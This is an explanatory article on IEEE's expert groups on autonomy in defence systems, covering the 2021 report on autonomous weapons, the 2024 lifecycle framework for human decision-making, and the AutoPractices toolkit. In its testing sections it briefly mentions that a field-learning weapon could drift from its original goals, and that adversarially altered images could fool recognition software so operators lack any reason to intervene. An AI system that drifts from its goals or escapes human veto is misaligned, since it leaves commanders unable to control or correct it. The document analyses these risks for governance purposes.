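# The IEEE Standards Association's Research Group on AI and Autonomy in Defence Systems

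## What is the research group, and where did it come from?

The Research Group on Issues of AI and Autonomy in Defence Systems is a group of experts on military AI that was hosted by the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which writes technical standards. The group's main work is IEEE's white paper *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (October 2024), which follows human decisions through the whole life of a military system. An earlier group, which IEEE SA convened in 2020, published a report on autonomous weapons in 2021. The two groups are easy to confuse, and they shared at least one member.

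### IEEE and its kinds of document

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association. It had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries, according to the 2017 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guide to the ethics of autonomous systems. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, produced 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi.

A standard sets pass-or-fail requirements for a product or process. IEEE SA's Standards Board authorises a project, a working group drafts the text, a balloting group votes on it and the board approves the result. If nobody revises the standard within ten years, it loses its active status. Some of these standards concern defence. For example, 15288.1-2014 sets requirements for systems engineering on defence programmes. Another project, P24748-8, defines entry, exit and success criteria for each technical review of a defence programme,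 so that buyer and supplier can agree in advance what the review has to establish.

A white paper gives advice and contains no requirements, so no manufacturer can claim to conform to one. Catalogue entries can be misleading about this. IEEE's digital library tags *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) "IEEE Standard" and gives its status as "active". A standards shop that offers the 63-page paper free of charge has entered "IEEE White paper" in the field for the standard's number. The "active" status applies only to the document and does not mean that the group still meets or that anyone has to follow the advice.

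### Terms the debate depends on

Both groups started from autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, described them in a 2013 report as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Righetti et al. (2018), writing for IEEE's robotics society, say the international debate began with that report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines AWS more briefly as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (quoted in Bode et al., 2023).

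No definition of AWS has general agreement. ICRC (2014) noted this after a meeting with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts, and the disagreement has lasted. RAND, an American research organisation, told an Australian inquiry that the United States, China and the United Kingdom use similar definitions that differ "to some legally significant degree", according to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. These differences matter because a government that defines AWS narrowly enough can support a ban on them without giving up any weapon it owns.

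A decision-support system analyses data or proposes actions, but a person still formally decides. Ingvild Bode, an international relations scholar who co-chaired the research group, writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that a military can use such a system to gather and present data from many sensors, to predict what may happen next, or to recommend a course of action. These systems fall outside most definitions of AWS, yet they can affect who gets attacked. Bode points to automation bias, the well-documented tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. This tendency grows stronger under pressure.

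Human control is the disputed requirement that people keep enough influence over the use of force. Many writers call it "meaningful human control", but they don't agree on what that requires. They usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must authorise each use of force. A human on the loop supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. With the human off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without oversight. Bode uses the term AWS only for this last arrangement. She also doubts that the loop is a good guide to control, because a person who approves a machine's choice at the last moment may contribute very little. This is one reason she and others look at earlier stages, such as the preparation of data.

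International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its core texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977. Among other things, it obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. States discuss what IHL means for AWS in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The GGE meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's members set up the GGE in December 2016.

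### The weapons chapter that IEEE left out

In that same month, an IEEE programme called the Global Initiative released the first draft of its ethics guide, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), for public comment. More than a hundred people contributed, and Winfield recalled that they worked mostly in phone meetings and to a very demanding timetable. One of the eight committees, titled "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", dealt with weapons, and its chapter was twelve pages long.

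The committee wrote that AWS operating without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", and that engineers who build AWS to target people act unethically. It said any system for use against humans should be semi-autonomous, with a person's control of the critical functions secured by, for instance, a hardware interlock. It also said a commander should be present and aware of events on the ground as they happen. The committee did allow for defensive systems aimed at objects, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells within seconds. It conceded that once these systems are running, an operator can do little except decide when to switch them off.

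Its most useful work was on definitions. The committee proposed using "autonomy" only to mean delegating decisions to a machine, and applying the word to each function of a system separately. A weapon might search for targets by itself but let a person choose among them, or the reverse. On this view, the autonomy that matters is no more mysterious than that of a chess program, whose author has not worked out in advance what it should do in every position.

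The committee also examined the phrase "in the loop". Suppose a weapon requests permission to fire and an operator grants it. Permission given within a second probably still fits the situation, but after several minutes the situation may have changed. Either the operator then has to check again at a critical moment, or the machine has to determine how much change is too much. It is also unclear whether one permission covers a single shot or an indefinite attack on the same target. The committee left these questions open and asked for a workshop of militaries, humanitarian organisations and others to settle good practice.

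Several of its other recommendations were things an engineer could build or an institution could adopt:

- logs that record who authorised what, and tamper-proof storage for the authorisation signals
- human-control hardware that is not physically separate from the weapon's operating hardware, so that nobody can easily convert the weapon to full autonomy later
- markings, inside and out and in the software, that tie a weapon to whoever deployed it
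- limits on ammunition, and "circuit breakers" to slow an escalation between opposing systems
- professional codes that cover what members create as well as how they behave
- a common set of protocols for verifying and validating such weapons, since no standard for this existed

The last item is the one closest to IEEE SA's ordinary business, and it asks for a standard.

The chapter was weaker on geopolitics. The committee asserted that wide adoption of AWS would destabilise international security and could produce "scalable weapons of mass destruction", because a few people could launch very many weapons. The reasoning is plausible, but the committee's suggested further reading was a think-tank poster and a leaflet from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group critical of such weapons.

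A second draft of the guide, released in 2017, still had a weapons chapter, but the first full edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* of 2019, left it out. In the acknowledgements, the editors wrote that they could not include the chapters on weapons, extended reality and the safety of artificial general intelligence "for timing reasons". Once IEEE had reviewed and accepted these chapters, they might be added to the guide or appear in other IEEE publications. The editors thanked Peter Asaro for leading the weapons committee. Asaro is a philosopher at The New School in New York and co-founded the robot arms control group whose leaflet the committee had recommended, as Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016) notes.

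Timing may well be the whole explanation, but it is a weak one, because the chapter's first version had been public for more than two years. The 2019 edition drops the specific positions on weapons but keeps a general line in its summary on law, where the contributors ask governments and industry to identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to machines. The dropped positions had never been IEEE policy, since the guide carries a notice that its contents are the views of its contributors.

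IEEE still counts the guide among the research group's foundations. The IEEE scope statement for the 2024 framework dates the guide to 2019, but the accompanying link goes to version 2, the draft that still had the weapons chapter.

### Two groups, two documents

In 2020 IEEE SA convened a new expert group to consider why principles for autonomous weapons systems are so hard to put into practice. Its findings appeared in 2021 as *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems*. Citations list seven authors: Bloch, Conn, Garcia, Gill, Llorens, Noorma and Roff.

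Heather Roff had compiled an international database of weapons with some autonomous capability, and held research posts at Arizona State University and Oxford in 2016. Gill is most likely Amandeep S. Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the first sessions of the GGE and wrote the introduction to a United Nations paper on lethal autonomous weapons. Ariel Conn is a writer and consultant with degrees in English, physics and geophysics. She used to work with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. She interviewed Roff and Asaro for the institute in November 2016, two weeks before the first draft of the ethics guide came out.

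Conn went on to lead the research group, and her biography at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) does not clearly separate it from the earlier group. The biography describes the research group and its work on a framework, then lists the 2021 report among the publications "from this effort". IEEE's scope statement separates the two more clearly. It attributes the 2021 report to "a predecessor independent group under IEEE SA auspices" and says that the research group's work builds on it. IEEE's account is the better one to follow on authorship because IEEE published the framework, so citing the 2021 report as the research group's position attributes it to the wrong body. The biography is still good evidence that Conn saw the two projects as one continuous effort.

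IEEE's scope statement gives no founding date for the research group. If the 2021 report came from a predecessor, the group probably formed in 2021 or later, and it existed before the framework came out in October 2024. An expert list from HCSS (2024) names Bode as the group's co-chair in an entry that refers to autumn 2024 as still to come, which suggests the group existed before that autumn.

Bode, a scholar of international relations, is a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, where she directs the Center for War Studies. She has led a project, funded by the European Research Council, on how military practice with AWS changes international norms in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The group's other known leader is a science writer. Neither biography mentions military service or work for an arms manufacturer.

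The rest of the membership is harder to describe. Bode cites the white paper under the group's collective name, while other citations begin with Sten Allik. IEEE's catalogue entry has no list of authors, so a reader cannot tell from it how many officers, lawyers, engineers or company employees took part, or whether anyone came from China or Russia. This omission matters because the paper offers guidance to all of these people. A defence ministry will want to know whether anyone who has bought or operated such a system helped to write the advice.

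It is unclear whether the group still exists. The undated HCSS biography uses the present tense to describe Conn as leading it. Bode writes in her January 2025 policy brief, published three months after the framework, that she "served" as co-chair. The past tense may mean that the group had finished its task, or only that Bode had stepped down.

The work does not appear to have led to a standard. IEEE's undated official page for *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* lists no active projects or approved standards from the same working group. The verification standard that the weapons committee asked for in 2016 is therefore not among the group's listed projects.

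## What did the 2021 report find hard about governing autonomous weapons?

By 2021, most governments in the UN talks accepted that people should keep meaningful control over weapons. The 2020 expert group wanted to know why engineers could do so little with that agreement. In their report, the experts sorted more than 60 specific difficulties into ten categories. Ariel Conn explained the motive at a robotics workshop in May 2022, saying that "meaningful human control" is hard to turn into anything people can act on and harder still to turn into executable code (Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton, 2022, *Report on the ICRA'22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

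### From definitions to rules

The ten categories come in a rough order, and *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021) describes them as steps. Clear technical definitions let lawyers state specific obligations, which then support guidelines for designing, developing, testing, operating and verifying the weapons. Each step needs a different mix of skills, from robotics and law to military history, so no single profession can complete them all.

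Surrender shows why the order matters. IHL forbids an attack on a person who is surrendering. Before anyone can build that rule into a weapon that recognises people, someone has to define surrender by signs a sensor can register, such as raised hands or a dropped rifle. Lawyers can then say how reliably the weapon must recognise those signs and what it must do in doubtful cases. The test team needs both the definition and these requirements before it can decide which scenes to stage and what counts as a failure. If the definition is vague, the team can still run tests, but a pass won't show that the weapon is lawful. In practice the work also returns to earlier steps, because a failed test may reveal that the definition was unusable.

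The first obstacle is imprecise language. Conn told the workshop that a huge technological gap separates today's advanced drones from general AI, yet people in the debate use the same words for both. One delegate may picture a drone that circles until it detects a radar, while another pictures a machine with something like human judgement. They will disagree about the danger without noticing that they mean different things.

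People also confuse AI with autonomy. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an anti-personnel mine works automatically but contains no AI, while a robot may use machine learning to plan its route without causing concern. They add that most definitions of AWS cover some existing weapons already considered legal.

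This difficulty persists. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an overview of existing definitions, notes that a House of Lords committee criticised the United Kingdom in 2023 for having no operational definition. A 2026 paper with the same main title offers a scheme for fitting definitions to particular purposes. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) writes that a dozen years of international efforts to regulate these weapons have gone round in "widening circles".

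Human control is just as hard to define. Anyone who uses a weapon is uncertain about some of its effects. At the workshop she chaired, University of Pennsylvania philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus proposed asking how much uncertainty a person in a given role may have and still act responsibly. For instance, a commander might not need to know the exact minute of a strike, but might have to know that the weapon can't leave a certain area.

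The proposal turns an abstract phrase into a question that design and testing can help to answer, though it does not set the limit. The ICRC (2026) objects that the user of an AWS cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. Under Titus's approach, states would have to decide which of these unknowns a commander may accept.

The legal step also involves vagueness. Claire Finkelstein, a professor of law and philosophy, told the same workshop that people in a war zone fall along a spectrum from armed combatants, whom a soldier may always target, to unarmed civilians, whom a soldier may never target. Even experienced soldiers struggle to judge the cases in between, let alone explain their judgements, yet an engineer would have to write a specification for them.

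### Testing a weapon that changes

Conn discussed testing at more length in *How Can We Make Sure Autonomous Weapons Are Used Responsibly?* (2022), an article for the institute's magazine, IEEE Spectrum. Militaries usually want proof that a weapon acts consistently and legally and won't harm their own soldiers, and commanders tend not to use a weapon they distrust. But she wrote that standardised testing for AWS "simply doesn't exist". IEEE's weapons committee had asked for common protocols of this kind six years earlier, in 2016.

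A test result applies to one version of a system under certain conditions. This is rarely a problem for an artillery shell, because the next shell is nearly identical. But software changes after delivery, and an update can alter how a weapon behaves or introduce a bug that makes it erratic. The developer at least knows when the update went out and can repeat the tests if someone is willing to pay for them.

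Learning in the field is a harder problem, because a weapon that adjusts its behaviour in response to experience changes without a release date, and its users may not notice. Conn warned that new information could even cause a system to drift from its original goals. Two copies of the same weapon sent to different places could differ after a few weeks, and neither would exactly match the system that the testers approved.

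An army could avoid much of this by switching off learning before deployment and retesting every new version. But the weapon would then adapt more slowly to an enemy's tactics, and quick adaptation may be the reason for wanting a learning system. Unfamiliar surroundings could also still bring out behaviour that no tester had seen. Legal review has the same weakness as testing. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but a review done before deployment cannot cover what the weapon learns later.

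Even a weapon that never learns may be hard to test as a whole. Different organisations often design and program its sensors, communications and onboard computers, which can each pass their own tests but fail in combination. For example, a camera may work well at dusk, but its recognition software may have only processed images taken in daylight. Ten components form 45 pairs, and some faults appear only when three or more parts interact. Conn and colleagues still described this as a problem in 2025, writing that an error in one component can set off a chain of others and that investigators may struggle to find the cause because the dependencies are often indirect. Some of these dependencies lie outside the weapon, in networks and in what its users type.

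Another difficulty is that many autonomous systems are getting smaller while having to do more computing on board, possibly out of contact with a commander. Conn asked whether a weapon could keep to the law for a whole mission after losing its communications link. Without the link, a person can no longer veto the weapon's actions, so a weapon that was supervised at launch may end up unsupervised. A trial with a working link gives little evidence about how the weapon would behave without one. Conn also asked how a military would protect the data on a weapon that an enemy captured.

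Developers try to guard against cyberattacks, but Conn worried about what happens when one succeeds. It is unclear what test would reveal that someone had hacked the weapon, or how a user would know to run it. Certifying the weapon before deployment doesn't solve this, because the attack comes afterwards.

Some attacks don't require breaking into the software. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, discuss the vulnerabilities of AI as a challenge to human control. Their title alludes to a well-known laboratory result in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person would see no difference, but image-recognition software labelled it an ostrich. The military worry is that software could label a bus as an armoured vehicle, and an operator who sees only the label would have no reason to intervene. People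 on the ground can also use simpler deceptions, such as disguises and decoys, and Conn and colleagues ask whether recognition systems can cope with these.

An average can also hide failures. Conn accepted that software can sort images far faster than human analysts and get most of them right, but noted that such software is known to treat some groups worse than others. Suppose it misidentifies 30% of people in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 2% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is only 4.8%. Testers need data detailed enough to separate the groups if they are to find the problem. Getting that data takes time and money, and Conn and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off.

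The Spectrum article names no particular weapon and reports no trial. It makes a good case that these failures can happen, but doesn't establish how often they do or which matters most. A buyer with a limited test budget would need to know both.

### The question of a ban

Neither Conn nor the Pennsylvania academics attribute a position on a ban to the 2021 report. In her article, Conn wrote that if developers cannot solve the technical problems, a machine's decision to kill is probably neither legal nor trustworthy, but she did not say that they could never solve them. She expected autonomy to arrive in small increments, making it hard to tell when a weapon had crossed a line. She tentatively suggested looking at each technology as it appears and asking whether society would want a weapon that has it.

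The report's contributors have since emphasized different problems. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who co-wrote the report, told the 2022 workshop that existing IHL will not be enough for AWS. She saw a rough consensus on human control that would bring certain prohibitions and further regulation, and called for urgent progress. Conn and her 2025 co-authors argue that states cannot meaningfully regulate AWS as a class of weapon, because designers can add autonomy to almost anything. They would assess specific capabilities instead, much as IEEE's weapons committee had wanted to apply the word "autonomy" to each function separately.

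These positions are partly compatible. A state could ban one capability, such as automatic attacks on people whom software picks out by their faces, without defining AWS at all. Capabilities are also easier to define than AWS. But the danger that the ICRC describes arises when a weapon both matches what its sensors detect against a general profile of a target and strikes with no further human decision. Each part might look acceptable by itself. Conn and colleagues see this risk and want developers to record how capabilities interact, though that raises the testing problem again. The ICRC still calls for binding prohibitions and restrictions on AWS.

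At the workshop, Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of the robot maker Clearpath Robotics, said he preferred requirements to prohibitions because a manufacturer can more easily prove that a product has a standard feature than that it lacks a prohibited one. This argument suits a standards organisation, but it is less useful for deciding whether some weapons should exist.

### How engineers responded

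In the Spectrum article, Conn invited readers to answer questions about the 2021 report by 7 December 2022, about five weeks after the article came out. She hoped that people who build other autonomous systems would explain how their fields handle similar problems. IEEE does not mention these comments in its scope statement for the 2024 framework, so it is unclear how many people replied or whether their answers changed anything.

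The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP, made a more ambitious attempt. Its faculty began to look at the social effects of weaponised robots in 2020 and held a symposium on 24 May 2021, the month IEEE SA published the report. One of the organisers, Daniel Koditschek, wanted roboticists to identify terms that needed technical definitions and standards, and to work out what ethical education their profession required. According to his slides, *Toward Roboticsts’ Ethics for Robots’ Design and Use* (2021), his group had raised some $45 million over about 40 years, roughly 87% of it from the US Department of Defense. Roboticists with this kind of funding know the customer well, but they could also lose funding if the rules become strict.

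By November 2021 the laboratory planned to respond to the report "as quickly as possible". Miracchi and colleagues hoped that a workshop at ICRA, IEEE's international robotics conference, would produce working groups to draft ethical guidelines for designers and give governments technical advice on matters such as human control. IEEE's robotics society might eventually endorse a common position, which would carry more weight than another open letter from prominent individuals.

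The workshop took place in Philadelphia on 27 May 2022. Its title, *Addressing Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use and Governance* (2022), closely followed the report's. About 200 people registered, but only about 60 attended in person and 15 remotely. Koditschek and colleagues found that the discussions overlapped substantially with the report, especially on how hard it is to predict and explain what these systems do, and therefore to verify them.

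The participants also raised two needs that the organisers did not find in the report: more systematic ethics education, and incentives for researchers to be honest about what their technology can't do. Such honesty would help with testing, because a test team can look for a weakness much more efficiently if the developer has admitted to it. But a researcher who depends on grants or sales has reasons to keep quiet. Ruzena Bajcsy, who founded the laboratory, told the workshop that roboticists must not oversell their work to sponsors.

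About thirty people, roughly half of them students, said they would join a continuing group. GRASP Lab's undated page on the initiative lists the symposium, the workshop and the workshop report, but no guidelines from the working groups and no position that the robotics society has adopted. IEEE TechEthics has put talks from the workshop online.

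## How does the 2024 framework follow human decisions through a system's life?

The research group arranged human decisions by when people make them, from the first proposal for a system to its retirement, whereas the 2020 expert group had sorted the difficulties it identified by subject. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) is a white paper for people who make decisions about autonomous and intelligent systems (AIS), especially in the military. AIS is a wider term than AWS, covering both a drone that picks its own targets and software that only advises a commander.

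The research group wanted to help these readers work out what a system must be able to do for its users to obey the law, and who is responsible for the system at each point. It also hoped to inform ethical debate. In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) describe the method as examining a system's whole life and identifying who should be responsible for each stage.

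### The nine stages

Earlier writers had applied lifecycle models to military AI, but the research group divided the lifecycle more finely, into nine stages. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit the AutoPractices Project built on the framework, names the people most involved at each stage and recommends what they should do. The table below combines IEEE's stages with the toolkit's account of people and decisions, though the last column is partly inference.

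| Stage | Who mainly decides | A typical decision | What it settles for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Political and strategic leaders | What the system is for, and where and against what to allow its use | The limits that designers build in and testers check |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers, developers | Which training data to use and what to show on the screen | Where the software is reliable and what an operator can see |
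| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Military procurement officials | Whether a supplier's product fits the original purpose | How far the armed forces depend on that supplier |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Engineers and computer scientists, with legal and ethical advisers | Whether the system is ready, needs changes or should stay out of service | Which uses have evidence behind them |
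| 5. Considering the human | Officials who design and run training | What users must learn about the system's limits | Whether users can spot and reject bad output |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders and senior officers | Whether AI is the right tool, given the risk of escalation | When commanders may use the system |
| 7. Operational-level command and control | Commanders | Which missions fall within the planned conditions | How much time and freedom units have |
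| 8. Tactical employment | Commanders and operators | Whether to accept, check or override an output | What happens, and what the logs contain |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders who have used the system, with other experts | Whether to keep, update, pause or retire it | Where the next version starts |

A headquarters coordinates forces across a campaign at the operational level, while units carry out particular missions at the tactical level. The toolkit covers both levels together because largely the same practices apply to them.

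The research group numbered the stages but didn't intend a fixed order. Some stages have to follow others, since a system must exist before anyone can test it, but the group writes that many of the rest "may have significant overlap". Stage 6 is the clearest case, because a government that bought and tested a weapon before asking whether it might escalate a conflict could then change little except its orders.

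Stages can also recur inside other stages. The AutoPractices Project describes "tiny AI lifecycles" during use, in which a system gathers new data and its underlying model is trained further. The unit in the field then has to evaluate the updated system and report back to the testers.

### Activities that continue throughout

The research group also identified five activities that go on through all nine stages:

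- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
- settling responsibility and accountability, and transferring knowledge
- considering the human, which means training, education and human-system integration
- TEVV, along with monitoring, updates, interoperability and maintenance
- assessing risk

The framework's nine stages and five activities make 45 combinations, and each may require someone to do work and keep a record. Knowledge transfer is probably the least familiar of the five activities. A developer might know, for example, that the training images contain no snow. That developer may have changed jobs by the time a unit takes the system to the Arctic, so the unit has to get the warning some other way.

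The framework lists both "considering the human" and TEVV twice, as a stage and as an activity, because the two entries cover different work. In the "considering the human" stage, officials prepare particular users for a particular system. The activity covers the work needed before and after that. Before the system exists, planners must estimate how much training people will need, and a later software update can make existing training out of date. Human-system integration, which means fitting a system to the people who work with it, starts when designers decide how much information a screen should show.

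TEVV works in the same way, with a main round of tests before deployment and further checks whenever the system changes. Listing the work as a stage as well as an ongoing activity is useful because a stage can have a budget and an official in charge. When all teams share responsibility for an activity, each can easily assume that another is doing it.

### A command-and-control system, stage by stage

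Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, and Adam Hepworth, a lieutenant colonel who directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, work through a hypothetical example. In it, an AI-enabled command-and-control system links a tactical unit's aerial drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and crewed vehicles. The system helps the commander find and track threats, and proposes actions. They divide the example into four phases, so expanding it to nine stages requires some invented details, each marked here by the word "suppose".

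Before development, planners decide what the system can and cannot do and what the commander's role will be. In the example, if the commander makes no decision about a possible action, the system stops there. If the planners had instead given the commander thirty seconds to veto an attack, a distracted commander would approve it by doing nothing. The first rule keeps the commander "in the loop", while the second keeps the commander only "on the loop". Everyone who later designs, tests or teaches the system has to work with the rule the planners chose.

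During research and development, engineers consider each type of vehicle separately, because the laws and policies for one domain may conflict with those for another once the vehicles work together. If they train the recognition software mainly on images of deserts, it may be unreliable in a forest, and whoever sends it there needs to know that.

Assaad and Hepworth's framework has no procurement phase. The commander in the example has to verify each threat before acting. If the army buys ground vehicles that transmit only the label "threat" and a confidence score, without images, a purchasing official has made that check nearly worthless, probably without meaning to.

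At the TEVV stage, testers examine each vehicle and then the whole network. They also test the commander and the operators in simulations and live trials. Suppose the testers include ten faulty proposals among a hundred, and commanders approve eight of the ten. The combination of people and machine has failed, even if every sensor is working perfectly.

When training users, the instructors could respond to this result by, for example, adding false alarms to exercises so that commanders get used to rejecting the system's proposals. This may well help, but commanders will still lack the images that the vehicles don't send.

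Suppose the government then posts the unit to a tense border. Ministers might let the system track vehicles there but forbid it to propose attacks, because one error could start a war. At the operational level, headquarters might tell each commander to supervise four missions at once, when the testers had assumed one. The commander would then have, on average, a quarter of the time to check each threat, even though the software hasn't changed.

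Assaad and Hepworth describe tactical employment most fully. Teams of people and machines search areas of interest. When they detect a possible threat, human and autonomous team members cross-check it before it goes to the commander, who verifies it with the help of a human-led legal review. The commander decides whether the threat is a high priority, and the system proposes specific actions. After authorising one, the commander keeps watching in case the threat is no longer valid.

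After the action, the system sends an autonomous reconnaissance team to confirm the result and updates its records. Assaad and Hepworth expect that comparing predicted with actual outcomes will increase confidence in the system. But if the reconnaissance vehicles use the same recognition software as the vehicles that found the target, they could repeat any mistake those vehicles made and record it as a success. People reviewing the system at stage 9 would then need evidence from another source before deciding to keep using it.

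Assaad and Hepworth write that the example demonstrates the effectiveness of their model. It shows that a project team could fill in the model for a complicated system. But because the system is imaginary, the example can't show that the model would catch a fault that ordinary engineering practice would miss.

### A version with four stages

For this example, Assaad and Hepworth use a model with only four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy. Engineers already organise projects in roughly this way. Part of the argument is that AI needs fewer new procedures than people tend to assume, because systems engineering has long dealt with complex systems such as aircraft.

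Assaad and Hepworth also kept only three of the five activities: legal and policy evaluation, the human, and risk. This leaves 12 combinations of phase and activity instead of 45, and they set out what the team has to produce for each. During planning, for instance, the team drafts a risk assessment that covers legal compliance and training as well as technical faults. During deployment, it writes a new assessment for each operating environment. Someone has to take responsibility for each activity in each phase, and the team documents who.

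Most of the cuts concern people outside the engineering team. Procurement disappears, and political and strategic considerations no longer have their own stage. Both levels of command become part of deployment. Maintenance replaces the final review, so there is no set point at which anyone must consider retiring the system. Testing becomes part of development, which could leave the builders checking their own work. The two dropped activities survive in part, since the model still includes testing, maintenance and named responsibility. Passing knowledge from one group to the next has no clear equivalent, though the records would help.

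Assaad and Hepworth also set ethics aside, as too broad and subjective to define in a short policy note. They accept that it is essential to responsible military AI as a whole, but their model covers only part of that. In the first activity they replaced "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements". A team can more easily tell when it has met a requirement than when it has dealt with a concern. But some concerns matter before any rule covers them. The AutoPractices Project, for example, asks planners to consider whether routine use of a system will weaken people's own skills. A commander who relied on the command-and-control system for years might lose the ability to assess a threat without it. A team could meet every legal requirement without ever discussing this risk.

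The difference between four stages and nine also reflects two meanings of "lifecycle". Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues explain in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) that engineers mean a largely linear series of phases that brings a system into operation, while lawyers and social scientists often mean the continuing interaction between a technology and the institutions and people around it. The four-stage model fits the engineers' meaning. IEEE's framework mixes the two, which helps explain why political considerations appear in the middle of its list.

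### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices Project kept all nine stages and added detail to them. The project, based at the University of Southern Denmark and funded by the European Research Council, aims to find working practices that strengthen "human agency" in the military use of AI. Its researchers define human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in a given context, to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

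Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team surveyed experts with eight open-ended questions and held interviews. They grouped the answers into eight themes and discussed them at two workshops in May and June 2025, then sent a draft of the toolkit to the 21 people who attended. Altogether, 49 people took part in a personal capacity, including lawyers, military personnel, engineers and members of civil society groups. Assaad and Hepworth were among them, as was Denise Garcia, who co-wrote the 2021 report.

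The finished toolkit, published in January 2026, contains 54 sets of practices. Eleven are for the stage before development, which has more than any other. Six are for operational and tactical use combined, and only three are for procurement. That is thin coverage of procurement, because many armed forces buy AI systems ready-made, and the project acknowledges that such purchases make it hard to involve users in the early stages.

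In one of the early practices, planners set risk thresholds and require more human intervention as the risk rises. In a high-risk case, several operators might have to review a targeting decision, or the unit might deliberately slow down. In another practice, developers record where the training data came from, who labelled it and which regions it covers, and they make sure that other people read and understand the record.

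A third practice borrows the "black box" from civil aviation. The military would collect information about malfunctions and accidents during use, either in a physical recorder or over a network connection to remote storage. A remote recorder would be little use if an enemy jammed the connection. The researchers also say the practice requires AI whose reasoning people can interpret, but they note elsewhere in the toolkit that large language models are explainable only to a limited extent. Investigators might therefore learn what such a model recommended without learning why it did so.

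Good practices can also conflict, as the workshop participants found in a scenario by Conn and Bode about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. The vehicles could choose which data to send to their operators, or they could send everything and cause delays on a limited network. Later, a vehicle refers an unknown object to the operator, who recognises it as harmless. If the operator can tell the swarm to treat that object as harmless from then on, the vehicles will stop referring it, but their error rate could change in the middle of a mission. Logging the object and waiting for a new round of testing keeps the error rate fixed, but the vehicles keep referring the same object to the operator.

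Bode (2026) took some of the toolkit's practices to United Nations exchanges in June 2026, where she argued that nobody can consider the use of a system in isolation from the earlier stages. This is not independent uptake of the framework, because Bode co-chaired the research group and led the AutoPractices Project, and Conn, who led the research group, was also on the project team. In *Map of Practices*, an interim document from the project, Nadibaidze (2025) called IEEE's framework the most comprehensive one designed for the military context. That praise is not independent either, since Nadibaidze prepared the document with Bode.

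The survey's design is another reason for caution. The questionnaire listed the nine stages before the first question, so it is unsurprising that the answers fit them. An open question about when people make the important decisions would have better tested whether practitioners divide a system's life in the same way.

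## Does the framework help to settle who is responsible?

If a military system kills the wrong people, a good record of its lifecycle can show who made which decision. The framework can't make any of those people liable, because it is a white paper with no legal force. Conn and Bode, who co-wrote the framework, still think it could change how governments assign blame. In *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025), they argue that the people who shape a system before anyone uses it should answer for their choices.

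The framework uses "responsibility" in a legal sense, to mean whether a state has committed a wrongful act or a person has committed a war crime. "Accountability" is wider. It means officials and institutions have to answer for what they did, and people have some recourse when officials fail in their obligations.

### The argument for looking earlier

Conn and Bode begin with a common question in the international debate: what happens if an AIS misidentifies a target and attacks a civilian, and who will answer for it? They object that this wording treats the machine as the decision-maker and brings people in only afterwards. They would instead ask what happens if a person permits the deployment of a system that then harms civilians, and how responsibility passed from one group to another before that. They concede that new wording won't settle the hardest problems, such as how much human control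 is enough.

They then compare AIS with conventional weapons. When a conventional weapon causes unintended harm, they assume that someone misused it, someone made or bought a flawed weapon, or the weapon was physically damaged. Investigators can usually tell these causes apart because the weapon behaves predictably. Automation makes this harder. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, some of which can detect targets and fire without further human input, and failures involving such systems have brought down civilian aircraft. AI adds errors that are harder to predict, and nobody can recall a system that has lost contact with its users.

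An AIS is most autonomous while it is in use, so human control is weakest during the stage that most of the debate is about. People have more control earlier, when a designer can change the software or a buyer can refuse it. Conn and Bode conclude that decision-makers at any stage could, and possibly should, be accountable if their decisions made the outcome worse. They insist that political and military leaders remain responsible for the use of force, but point out that these leaders depend on what developers and testers tell them about the system.

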